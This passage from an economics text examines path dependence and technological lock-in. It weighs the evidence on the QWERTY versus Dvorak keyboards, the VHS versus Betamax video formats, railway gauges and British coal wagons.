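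Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledged that such failures can occur because some markets do not exist, some of the people affected are not yet born, and some people cannot coordinate. They expected remediable lock-in to be rare because anyone who stands to gain from a better path will pay for it. This claim about behaviour needs evidence from real markets. David objected to placing the whole burden of supplying that evidence on the critics of markets. He argued that economic theory gives no reason to presume that an outcome under increasing returns is close to the best one, so sceptics of lock-in should have to show that the losses are small. Either presumption can lead people to decide a case before they have examined it.

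### When harmful lock-in is most likely

Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, largely agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis, and argues that the two sides often talk past each other and that the debate is ultimately about policy. Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, recall how quickly theories of lock-in entered antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft. David wanted governments to keep technological options open for longer and to improve the information available before a market settles on one, rather than to pick winners. The two sides could disagree about these policy questions and still largely agree on where harmful lock-in is most likely.

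Inferior lock-in is most likely where nobody owns the better option. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis proposed requires someone who can charge later users, and nobody can do that for a free method or a public convention. The danger is greater if someone owns the inferior option, because the owner can subsidise it while nobody subsidises its rival.

The problem is worse when people do not know early on how valuable the better option is. An investor who does not expect B to improve has no reason to pay the first 20 adopters, and neither does a government with no better information. Liebowitz and Margolis would call the result regrettable and David would call it lock-in, but they could agree on how it happened.

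The number of users also matters. *Unlocking Technology*, an article on antitrust and innovation, goes further than Liebowitz and Margolis by arguing that coordination among consumers removes the problem of network effects and with it technological lock-in. This argument is most persuasive for markets where users can find one another and make a binding agreement. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes Dan Bogart's review of Puffert's book on railway gauges, according to which the people involved lacked perfect foresight but understood the feedback and tried to steer it towards their own standard. A few railway companies can at least attempt this. Millions of households would find it much harder to reach an agreement, and each could leave the effort to the others.

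Finally, harmful lock-in is likely where the people who will lose cannot pay the people who decide. In Arthur's table, the first adopter would give up 6 by choosing B. If everyone chose B, the hundredth adopter would gain 13.8, which is more than enough to compensate the first. But the hundredth adopter has not yet arrived when the first one chooses.

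## The typewriter keyboard dispute

The standard typewriter keyboard, called QWERTY after the first six letters of its top row, has two of the features that make harmful lock-in likely. Nobody owned the layout, and the offices and typists who used it were too numerous to bargain with one another. It has been the most famous example of lock-in since David's 1985 article, and also the most disputed.

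The dispute is about whether QWERTY is worse than a layout people could have had instead, and whether a different order of early events would have left typists with a different keyboard. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a good keyboard can win by luck and a poor one can win because it suited the machines of its day.

### David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. When a typist pressed a key, a metal typebar swung up and struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight. Bars that rose in quick succession tended to clash and jam. After a jam, every keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. According to David, Sholes spent six years improving the machine and rearranged its alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the clashes. In 1873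 his backer, James Densmore, persuaded the arms maker Remington to manufacture it.

The machine sold badly at first. It cost $125, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Some rival machines had no typebars, so their makers could arrange the keys as they liked. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer first came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, where the fingers rest, held DHIATENSOR. Those ten letters can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

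David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and whose teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and learners wanted a skill that would suit most offices' machines, so QWERTY machines and QWERTY training each became more useful as the other spread. Employers had little reason to teach typists a different layout, because the typists could take the skill to another firm.

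Engineers had also made it cheap to fit a machine with any keyboard, but retraining a typist who had memorised one layout was expensive. A maker who wanted more customers therefore did best to copy the layout typists already knew. David compared the process to the urn schemes that Arthur and his colleagues had studied, and thought that QWERTY's small early lead might have been enough to make it the standard once people expected it to win.

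David ended with a stronger claim, that the industry had standardised too early "on the wrong system". He thought the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard was better. W. L. Dealey and August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented it in the 1930s. David reported that its devotees held most of the world's speed-typing records, and that Apple's advertising promised 20 to 40 per cent faster typing. He also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that, within ten days of full-time work, the faster typing recovered the cost of retraining a typist.

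### The Navy's experiment

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. In *Typing Errors*, a later version of the argument for general readers of *Reason*, they describe their search for the Navy study. They could not get a copy from the Library of Congress or the National Archives, but eventually got one from Dvorak International. They suspected that few of the scholars who cited the study had ever read it.

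The Navy tested two groups of typists. In the first, 14 practised on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 per cent. In the second, 18 took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent from 29 words a minute, which would put them at about 37.

The groups may not have been comparable. Nobody recorded how the Navy chose the typists. The Dvorak group had roughly average intelligence scores and well above average dexterity, but started below the Navy's standard of competence. They could probably have improved a good deal on any keyboard. The Navy published no such scores for the QWERTY group. It is also unclear who trained that group, or whether its members had newly overhauled machines, as the Dvorak typists did.

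The testers also measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but for the QWERTY typists they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three of these typists initially scored zero. Since people improve with practice, averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Without it, the group would have gained up to 16 words a minute instead of 8, still less than the Dvorak group's 24. The averaging at the end hid some further improvement, but nobody can work out how much from the published figures.

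Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, seems to have run the experiment. He held the patent on the layout and had received at least $130,000 from a Carnegie body for earlier research. His earlier tests were no better controlled. In one comparison, seventh- and eighth-graders at the University of Chicago's laboratory school learned his layout while pupils at ordinary high schools learned QWERTY. The two groups took different tests and had lessons of different lengths. Dvorak's results could still have been right, but they needed an independent check.

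Liebowitz and Margolis added that the Navy's result was too good to be true. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, it would do so at least 23 times in a year, and they could not believe that large typing pools would turn down a return of 2,200 per cent. McCloskey similarly asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not changed keyboards. David considered this sceptical argument circular. His objection is good if the advantage is small, because an employer who pays for training may lose the benefit when the typist leaves. But few typists leave within ten days, so employers' general lack of interest is fair evidence against a benefit as large as the Navy reported, though not against a modest one.

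### Strong's test and the later estimates

In 1956 Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran an independent test of the two keyboards for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. Ten government typists learned Dvorak's layout and needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the Dvorak group improved more slowly. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, quote his finding that the Dvorak typists were also less accurate. He concluded that the cost of retraining could never be recovered.

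Strong's study has weaknesses too. Lewin notes that Liebowitz and Margolis thought it too careful to ignore, but not faultless. Its sample of twenty typists was small. The second phase may have favoured QWERTY, because the Dvorak group had just finished a hundred hours of intensive practice, while the QWERTY group was only starting and could still make the quick gains that often come with renewed training. Strong also tested only people who already knew QWERTY. That was the right test for an office deciding whether to retrain its staff, but a poor guide to which layout a beginner should learn.

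Other trials also found that switching is slow. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak's layout after 104 hours than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had reached at most 97.6 per cent of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Neither trial gave a second group extra practice on QWERTY, so neither can show whether the same amount of practice improves speed more on Dvorak or on QWERTY.

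Ergonomics researchers have compared the layouts in other ways, partly by analysing finger and hand movements. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited put Dvorak's layout 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent ahead of QWERTY. Two researchers at IBM concluded that no alternative had a realistically significant advantage for general typing. Puffert reports a higher estimate by Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than Dvorak's layout and other alternatives.

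Galbraith and Kay doubt that Dvorak's layout has any worthwhile advantage over QWERTY. Typists are generally faster when successive letters fall to different hands, and QWERTY made better use of alternating hands than Dvorak's layout did on a list of the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triplets. Fifteen sequences are a very small part of the language, so this is weak evidence against the earlier estimates. Galbraith and Kay are more persuasive about who types today, citing a study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group consisted of slow, careful typists, who would gain little from a faster layout.

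Even a small advantage could matter to someone who types for a living. Suppose a typist spends 100 hours regaining her old speed on Dvorak's layout and then becomes 5 per cent faster. She now saves about three minutes per hour, so she recovers the 100 hours after about 2,000 hours of typing. That is roughly a year for someone who types all day, and eight years for someone who types for an hour each working day. If the advantage is 10 per cent, she recovers the time twice as quickly, and if Strong was right that there is no advantage, she never recovers it. A beginner has to learn some layout anyway, so she does not lose time to retraining, but she does have to find machines with the right keys.

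### Typing schools and typing contests

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, pointed out that the modest estimates are a problem for the critics too. In ordinary competition, a product that performs even 2 to 6 per cent better should drive out its rivals unless something prevents it. Liebowitz and Margolis treated such a lead as negligible, but if it is real, David's account is still needed to explain why the better keyboard did not win.

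The critics' main historical argument concerns a typing contest in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. In the popular version of the story, Frank McGurrin, the only touch typist in the world, happened to use a Remington. He easily beat a rival who had to look for the keys on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout, and his win established QWERTY as the standard.

Liebowitz and Margolis searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found that such contests were common and that McGurrin had serious competition. At a New York contest a week after Cincinnati, he typed 95.8 words a minute and May Orr typed 95.2. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and his colleague George McBride reached 129 blindfolded.

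This refutes the popular story, but it does not support the critics' explanation that other keyboards competed with QWERTY and could not surpass it. Although speeds from separate events may not be comparable, Osborne's and McBride's give little reason to think that QWERTY won because it was the fastest.

Puffert replies that David's explanation never depended on the contest. David thought the contest had a modest effect, which was to show that eight-finger touch typing worked at a time when schools and manuals taught it only for QWERTY. Schools are essential to David's account because they turned QWERTY's small lead in machines into a growing lead in trained typists. Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed this claim about teaching by third parties.

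They did argue that makers of other keyboards could have taught typists themselves. In the 1880s and 1890s most buyers were offices without any typists, so a maker with a better layout could have sold training with the machine. As late as 1923, according to Reason, manufacturers were running placement services for typists. But Puffert found no evidence from them that makers offered such training in the years when touch typing spread. McBride's blindfolded performance proves that somebody could learn the Caligraph by touch, but one or two champions are weak evidence of what ordinary students learned. Much depends on how many early typists learned from makers rather than independent schools, and neither side produced figures.

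Both sides rely on some of the same facts. Resoldering a typewriter to give it a new layout cost only $5 in the 1930s, and Liebowitz and Margolis offer this as evidence that nothing stopped people from changing. David argues that cheap conversion helped QWERTY spread because it allowed every maker to adapt its machines to the typists.

### What the layout was designed to do

Kay approached the second question by asking why Sholes's keyboard was laid out as it was. The machine's 44 typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. The bars for the top two rows of keys alternated around one half of the ring, so nearly every letter in the QWERTY row had a numeral or punctuation mark on either side. The bars for the two lower rows alternated around the other half, where most of the letters had to hang side by side.

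Kay found that separating a list of common letter pairs, as many writers have supposed Sholes did, would have achieved almost nothing, since a plain alphabetical keyboard already separates all the most common pairs. QWERTY differs in that the letters it leaves side by side, such as D and X or F and V, hardly ever occur together in English. Kay tested this by counting how often neighbouring letters on the ring follow each other in two books. The table includes a count for Dvorak's layout from Kay's later work with Galbraith.

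| Text and machine | QWERTY | Dvorak | Alphabetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Life on the Mississippi*, on the 1873 machine | 146 | 2,358 | 5,599 |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, on the 1896 Remington No. 7 | 158 | 5,099 | 9,649 |

Someone typing Mark Twain's book on Sholes's machine would have met a pair of letters that risked a jam about once every 1,000 words with QWERTY, and once every 26 words with the alphabetical layout. QWERTY was therefore very good at preventing jams. The figures for Dvorak's layout assume that a maker would have kept Sholes's connections between keys and typebars.

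Two years later, Kay concluded in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY would beat Dvorak's layout every time if history could be rerun. But Dvorak's layout did not yet exist when QWERTY won. Kay's counts do not bear on the contest David described, which took place in the 1890s, when QWERTY's rivals included the Ideal keyboard on machines with no typebars to jam.

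Kay's account of what happened next even supports David. In 1897 the Underwood company introduced a typewriter whose bars struck the front of the paper, so that typists could see their work. The bars were arranged differently, which removed the protection against jamming that Sholes had built into QWERTY. On these machines Dvorak's layout would have reduced the risk of neighbouring bars jamming. Underwood still used QWERTY because, Kay writes, it was already locked in as the universal standard. Typists continued to have jams until IBM's Selectric replaced the bars with a rotating ball in 1961.

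Arthur, Margolis and the management scholar J.-P. Vergne published replies to Kay in 2013. Vergne's was titled "QWERTY is dead, long live path dependence", and Kay cites him for the point that increasing returns can make a good technology dominant as easily as a bad one. Margolis suggested trying the letter counts on European languages. Kay did so and found that the Italian, French and German layouts differ from QWERTY in ways that suit each language. For example, A and Z often appear together in Italian, as in *piazza*. The pairs that QWERTY brings together around the letter Z occur 3,375 times in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *I promessi sposi*. Italian typewriters had W in that position, and the corresponding pairs occur only 3 times.

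The same QWERTY pairs occur 1,330 times in a nineteenth-century Spanish novel. The Italian layout would have reduced this to 1, but the Spanish-speaking world got QWERTY. Kay tentatively suggests that this was because the market was too small to justify a special layout and American exporters supplied the machines. In Spain, at least, QWERTY spread despite fitting the language badly, which counts against Liebowitz and Margolis's view that its success abroad was a sign of its quality.

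### Design, accident and the telegraph

It is less certain that Sholes was aiming for the result Kay measured. Kay's comparison of QWERTY with a few other layouts shows that it was unusually good at preventing jams, but not that anyone planned it that way. Kay's *QWERTY and the search for optimality* offers more direct evidence of intent, since one of the layout's developers kept using the same principle to look for improvements after QWERTY was introduced.

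Galbraith and Kay also examined about six hundred letters and other documents in the Milwaukee Public Museum and found only a few minor references to the keyboard. They infer that Sholes and Densmore were protecting a trade secret. An 1878 patent shows the layout in a drawing but does not claim it, which fits that reading. A letter from November 1872 fits it less well. In it, Densmore told his stepson that he had had to unlearn the old keyboard, and that the change made "little or no difference", though it was better to have all the machines alike. He may have meant only how it felt to type. Still, the inventors may equally have written so little about the arrangement because they did not think it very important.

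The letters do refute the popular belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. In 1877 he boasted to Densmore that the machine could type two hundred words a minute.

Jamming may not explain the layout. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* quotes a Smithsonian article, updated in 2025, which says that some people think the layout was meant to prevent jams and others insist on a link with the telegraph. Koichi Yasuoka and Motoko Yasuoka argue for the telegraph link in *On the Prehistory of QWERTY*. In their account, the first keyboard came from a printing telegraph, its makers changed it repeatedly to suit operators taking down Morse code, and it became QWERTY without a single plan.

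David believed that Remington's mechanics made the last changes, putting all the letters of TYPE WRITER in one row so that a salesman could tap out the name quickly. Kay calculated that the seven different letters would all fall in the top row in only about one in 5,000 random arrangements, and took this as support for the story. But the top row was also the safest place for common letters, because the bars of other characters separated theirs. If Sholes had already put E, I, R and T there for that reason, the chance of W, Y and P joining them rises to 1 in 77. Galbraith and Kay now reject the salesman story, partly because Densmore coined the name, and he coined it as a single word.

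Kay has drawn different conclusions at different times from much the same facts. In 2011 he thought they strongly supported David and Arthur, because QWERTY was a superb solution to a problem that no longer exists. By 2013 he accepted lock-in but denied that luck had played any part. He and Galbraith now deny that QWERTY's survival is a case of path dependence.

These conclusions differ mainly over what counts as an accident. David explained in 1999 that the accidents in his theory are choices people made for reasons unrelated to what matters later, and that they need not be random or foolish. By this definition, even a careful design can be an accident. If Sholes arranged his letters to stop the type bars of an 1870s machine from jamming, he skillfully solved a real problem, but his reasons had nothing to do with how well people type on a computer.

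### What the case supports

Puffert thinks history has left people with a keyboard somewhat less efficient than the alternatives, though not nearly as bad as David's sources claimed. He also thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were right that changing it now would cost more than it gained. On that reading, QWERTY is not a remediable inefficiency, and nobody has produced good evidence that it ever was. The main gap in David's explanation is still the lack of figures on the typing schools.

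David objected to judging the case by today's keyboards alone. He wanted economists to add up what people lost by using a poor standard on every earlier kind of machine as well. Nobody has done this for QWERTY. Such a study would best start with the sixty or so years of front-striking typewriters, when QWERTY no longer protected against jams and Dvorak's layout might have done better.

Computer users can now switch keyboard layouts in software for free, but few do. Liebowitz and Margolis, and later Galbraith and Kay, see this as a sign that the alternatives to QWERTY have little to offer. It does suggest that most people expect no large gain from switching. But they would have to relearn how to type and would still find QWERTY on other people's machines, so a small advantage could easily go unused.

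The keyboard is even weaker evidence that a society cannot abandon a technology. Galbraith and Kay report that after its experiment the Navy ordered several thousand typewriters with Dvorak's layout, but that the Treasury blocked the order. By 1954 the federal government was considering the layout for its employees. It was a large enough employer to retrain many typists together and supply them with matching machines, which no single typist could have done. It commissioned Strong's study to help it decide, and kept QWERTY after he reported that switching would not be worthwhile.

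## The VHS and Betamax dispute

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that owners will pay to get a better technology adopted. The QWERTY keyboard could not test this argument because nobody owned the layout. Home video recorders are a better test because each of the two main formats had an owner trying to make it the standard. Sony began selling Betamax in Japan in spring 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in October 1976. Both formats recorded television on cassettes of half-inch tape, but a VHS cassette would not play in a Betamax machine.

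VHS eventually took almost the whole market, and people came to believe that the better format had lost. In an article for *Reason*, Liebowitz and Margolis quoted a *Los Angeles Times* writer who cited keyboards and video cassettes as proof that "market share and technical superiority are rarely related".

### How VHS overtook Betamax

*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) compiles yearly production figures for the two formats. The Beta column includes machines that Sony's partners built to its design.

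| Year | Beta (thousands) | VHS (thousands) | VHS share of the year's output (%) | VHS share of all machines made so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 39 | 36 |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 44 | 42 |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 60 | 52 |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 61 | 56 |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 66 | 61 |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 68 | 65 |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 72 | 68 |
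| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 75 | 70 |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 80 | 74 |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 92 | 80 |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 96 | 84 |
| 1987 | 669 | 39,767 | 98 | 87 |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 99.7 | 89 |

Sony's head start of about eighteen months did not lock the market in. At the end of 1977 there were 170,000 more Beta machines than VHS machines, but manufacturers made nearly 1.5 million recorders in 1978, more than in all earlier years combined. By the end of that year, VHS led in both annual production and the total number of machines.

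For years afterwards, Beta lost market share even though its sales did not fall. Its makers produced fourteen times as many machines in 1984 as in 1977, but VHS production grew even faster. Beta production began to fall in 1985 and then collapsed. By the end of the decade Sony was promoting a smaller 8mm tape, mainly for home movies, and eventually gave up Betamax.

### Arthur's explanation and the rental shops

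Arthur used the contest as an example in his 1990 Scientific American article *Positive Feedbacks in the Economy*. As Puffert summarises it, rental shops stocked more films in the format that more people owned, and new buyers chose the format with more films to rent. Arthur attributed the early changes in market share to luck, outside circumstances and "corporate maneuvering".

He was much more cautious than the newspapers about which format was better, writing that the market had not chosen the best outcome "if the claim that Beta was technically superior is true". He was less careful about dates, saying that the formats appeared at about the same time and began with roughly equal market shares.

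The feedback through rental shops did exist. Many British households already rented their televisions, and the rental companies Thorn and Granada, which had links with JVC and Hitachi, favoured VHS when they began renting out tapes. In the United States, sales and rentals of recorded cassettes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. By 1984 this was a billion-dollar business dominated by VHS. Zenith, the leading American television brand, switched from Beta to VHS that year.

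VHS already accounted for 60 per cent of video recorder output in 1978, when few people rented or bought films. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American recorder owners bought no recorded tapes. Even in 1983, 40 per cent of owners never used recorded tapes and only 8 per cent called them important. Cusumano and colleagues conclude that without rental shops, VHS would probably still have won in the long run, but Beta might have survived as a second format.

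Rental could have influenced the contest earlier if companies expected it. Manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so and thought that one format would win. Richard Rosenbloom, one of Cusumano's co-authors, told Puffert privately that the companies expected a single winner largely because they foresaw a market for recorded films. The companies' behaviour only partly supports this. The American electronics company RCA gave away two recorded cassettes with every machine in 1978, but as late as 1982 at least one leading American firm concluded that consumers would not accept tape rental.

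### Partners, factories and football

Sony lost partners through its own decisions. It had agreed on a common design with JVC and Matsushita for the U-Matic, a recorder that sold mainly to schools and other institutions. Sony's managers thought this compromise had delayed their entry into the home market. This time Sony began preparing its factories in autumn 1974, before it offered Betamax to any other company, so changes that a partner wanted would have been expensive.

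Sony also refused to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony turned it down, saying Betamax was not yet perfected, and Hitachi adopted VHS that December. Sony's Akio Morita later called it a mistake not to have worked harder to unite companies behind Betamax.

JVC was too small to supply the world by itself, so it let its partners help develop VHS and built machines for Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi to sell. By the end of 1976 it had won over all three, as well as its parent company, Matsushita, which was Sony's strongest rival. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had tried that summer to negotiate a single standard. Its officials favoured Sony because Betamax was already on sale, but the companies would not agree. A more forceful ministry might have made Betamax the Japanese standard.

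Colour television sales are a rough measure of a company's retail strength. The largest companies in each alliance together sold about a quarter of the world's colour televisions, but most smaller brands joined the VHS side. In 1976 the VHS companies had nearly 60 per cent of colour television sales in Japan, against 37 per cent for the Beta companies. In the United States the figures were 49 and 41 per cent.

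Matsushita then invested heavily in factories. In 1978 it could make 100,000 recorders a month, more than all other Japanese makers of either format combined. Cusumano and colleagues attribute a large part of the VHS advantage to this ability to deliver more machines, but their own figures suggest that the Beta companies were not held back by a shortage of factories. Those companies had an average capacity of 65,000 machines a month in 1978, or 780,000 a year, and made 594,000. Matsushita's scale may have mattered more through its prices. In 1977 Zenith was paying Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita.

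RCA, the most important American partner, chose VHS for its longer playing time. RCA had tested 200 recorders of its own design with customers in 1974 and concluded that a successful machine must record for at least two hours. The original Betamax recorded for one hour. By February 1977, when RCA was negotiating with Matsushita, VHS offered two hours and Sony was about to match it. RCA asked for a machine that "could record a football game", which meant at least three hours.

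Matsushita assigned 70 engineers to the problem, and within two months they had doubled the playing time to four hours by narrowing the recorded tracks and slowing the tape. JVC's staff objected that this would spoil the picture. RCA agreed to take about 50,000 of the machines by the end of the year. General Electric, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes then joined the VHS group because they thought the format RCA supported would probably become dominant in America. Positive feedback was therefore operating among distributors several years before it reached the rental shops.

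### Did buyers get the format they preferred?

Liebowitz and Margolis interpreted the same events as consumer choice. Sony and JVC had both found a way to fit more television onto a given length of tape. Sony used it to make a cassette the size of a paperback, while JVC used it to record for two hours. They argued that buyers cared more about playing time than cassette size. RCA advertised its VHS machine as "Four hours. $1000. SelectaVision." Zenith began charging only $996 for its Beta recorder, yet VHS took the lead in American sales a few months later.

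Liebowitz and Margolis called the result "decisive and immediate" and noted that VHS won separately in the United States, Europe and Japan. Judging by the production figures, the process appears to have been slower. Liebowitz and Margolis put Beta's world share at 12 per cent in 1983, whereas Cusumano and colleagues put it at 25 per cent of that year's production. The three victories were also not independent tests of consumers' preferences, because largely the same manufacturers supplied all three markets and the VHS group had more television brands in each.

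Their case against the claim that Betamax had a better picture is stronger. They quote a 1989 survey by Klopfenstein, which reports that *Consumer Reports* found VHS better in two reviews, Beta better in one and no difference in a fourth. Cusumano and colleagues, however, judge that VHS was not superior in picture quality and that "the truth may indeed have been the opposite". They also found that neither format kept an advantage in features, price or picture for long. For example, Sony introduced high-fidelity sound in April 1983 and Matsushita followed in May.

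Liebowitz and Puffert differ on whether the larger VHS cassette gave the format a lasting advantage. A recorder that runs the tape more slowly can record for longer, but the picture gets worse. Since a VHS cassette held more tape, a VHS machine could run its tape faster than a Beta machine could and still record for as long. Liebowitz argued in 2002 that this advantage was permanent, because at any given playing time VHS could offer the better picture. Puffert suggests that the important difference was temporary. For a time Sony's cassettes could not hold a whole football game, and this may have affected the outcome long after Sony had solved the problem.

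Both can be right, because the larger cassette could remain an advantage but matter less to buyers over time. Sony extended Beta's recording time to three hours in October 1978 and four and a half in March 1979, which was enough for a film or a football game. After that, the extra tape in a VHS cassette mattered mainly to people who wanted very long recordings or a slightly better picture. Reviewers would probably have preferred VHS more consistently if the extra tape had made the picture much better. But by early 1979 VHS had overtaken Beta and gained RCA and most of the other large American brands, so a difference that mattered a great deal for about a year and a half could have decided the contest.

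Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that buyers would not have lost much by staying with Beta, which could record for five hours by the early 1980s. This makes it harder to explain the near-total victory of VHS by its merits alone.

### Strategy and path dependence

Statistical studies of the American market attribute a large role to network effects. Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, estimated that the network advantage of VHS explains at least 70 to 87 per cent of the logarithm of its sales relative to Betamax's in each year from 1981 to 1988. For example, if VHS outsold Betamax by four to one and the network advantage explained 80 per cent of the logarithm, the ratio without that advantage would have been 4 to the power 0.2, or about 1.3 to one. Park also found that in the early 1980s the advantage came mainly from the expectation that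 VHS would grow faster. His data begin after VHS had taken the lead, so they help explain why the lead grew but not how it began.

Ohashi's *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986* (2003) found that Beta would probably have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its machines aggressively early on. This contradicts Liebowitz and Margolis, who saw no evidence that blunders or insufficient investment by Beta's owners had decided the outcome. Ohashi's result comes from simulating a hypothetical, and a later econometric paper, *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment*, notes that these early studies of video recorders left several issues unaddressed. But the result agrees with Morita's judgement and with the history of the alliances.

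If Ohashi is right, the outcome was path-dependent even though the companies acted deliberately throughout. Puffert argues that purposeful behaviour and path dependence worked together here, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis treated them as opposites. Sony refused to build Hitachi's machines for reasons to do with its brand and its experience with the U-Matic, and could not have known in 1975 how much the refusal would matter. Those reasons had nothing to do with which cassette would suit households better, so they count as accidents in David's sense of the word.

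The case also supports part of the argument about ownership. JVC and Matsushita invested in a late entrant because they expected to profit from its success, and they overcame a rival's lead that no individual buyer could have reversed. But according to a teaching case from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, JVC shared the VHS technology so openly that it earned little on its investment, whereas the argument assumes that the format's owner collects the rewards. JVC had won its partners largely by letting them share in the business.

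Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis refuted the suggestion that the market locked in to an inferior format, though he points out that Arthur never claimed anyone could have remedied such a mistake. The evidence suggests that the formats were about equally good, with VHS ahead for a time on the feature many buyers wanted most. If Sony's early decisions determined the winner, this is what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence, which does no harm. VHS's 99.7 per cent share in 1988 does not show which format was better, because strong network effects could have given the same share to a format that was slightly better than its rival, equally good or slightly worse.

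## Railways, reactors, pesticides and encryption standards

A household that regretted buying a Betamax recorder could switch to VHS for the price of a new machine. Switching costs far more when a technology is part of infrastructure that many organisations share, or when neighbours' choices change the conditions everyone has to work in. Economic historians have studied several such cases. Another is still in progress, as governments and companies hurry to replace the encryption that protects the internet.

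### Railway gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its two rails. More than half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the British engineer George Stephenson knew from a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle. According to Puffert, Stephenson never tried to work out the best gauge for the new steam railways and kept the one he was used to. His Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and many early railway builders in Britain, continental Europe and North America took it as their model.

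Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that gauges around the world would have developed differently if the rivals had won, or if Stephenson had gained his experience at almost any other mine. This is clearer evidence of an accident than the keyboard, because the alternative was a real proposal when the choice was made, and Stephenson's early career had nothing to do with how well trains would later run.

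Most engineers have preferred a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but the loss from his choice seems modest. Those who would choose a wider gauge today do not think the operating gains would repay the cost of conversion.

The variety of gauges has cost much more. From the late 1830s, builders of more powerful locomotives found Stephenson's gauge too cramped, and some civil engineers expected a wider track to improve speed, capacity and comfort. Many regions just starting to build railways therefore chose broad gauges. Changes in locomotive design soon removed much of their advantage. In the 1860s some engineers turned to narrow gauges, which allow sharper curves and so need fewer bridges and tunnels in hilly country. Both fashions had lasting effects, because a new line almost always adopted the gauge of the line it joined. By the 1870s six gauges were in widespread use in North America.

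Goods and passengers usually have to change trains where two gauges meet. Suppose a company has a broad-gauge neighbour at one end of its line and a standard-gauge neighbour at the other. If it converts alone, it pays for new track and gains very little, because the change of trains only moves from one end of the line to the other.

North American railways overcame this problem quickly once demand for long-distance traffic grew. Some companies expanded into systems that covered several regions, and a company that owns the lines on both sides of a break of gauge gets the whole benefit of removing it. Independent railways also cooperated to convert. Liebowitz and Margolis expect this kind of far-sighted, profit-seeking behaviour, and Puffert gives them credit for it.

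Spain still has a different gauge from France, and the difference has become more costly as the Spanish economy has integrated with the rest of the European Union. Puffert reports an estimate of $5 billion for conversion, which has been enough to rule it out. At 5 per cent, interest on that sum would be $250 million a year, so conversion would have to save at least that much to be worthwhile. A national government could order the change without winning over dozens of companies, so the main obstacle is the cost of the work.

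Converting to a common gauge would have been cheaper when the network was small, but few early builders foresaw how much traffic would cross between regions. Puffert therefore attributes the inefficiency to limited foresight rather than market failure. India and Australia have only recently made much progress in resolving gauge differences that are more than a century old. Every region that has settled on a single gauge has settled on one of the earliest gauges.

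### British coal wagons

In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed carriages" used to move coal on British railways. He thought Britain could not easily replace them because its terminals, tracks and sidings had developed around small wagons. David's ideas about technical interrelatedness grew out of the literature that Veblen started.

Many of the wagons belonged to the collieries. In the mid-nineteenth century this arrangement suited the railways as well, and regulators gave wagon owners legal rights so that the railways could not take advantage of them. By the early twentieth century these rights had become a heavy burden, because a railway had to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners high compensation.

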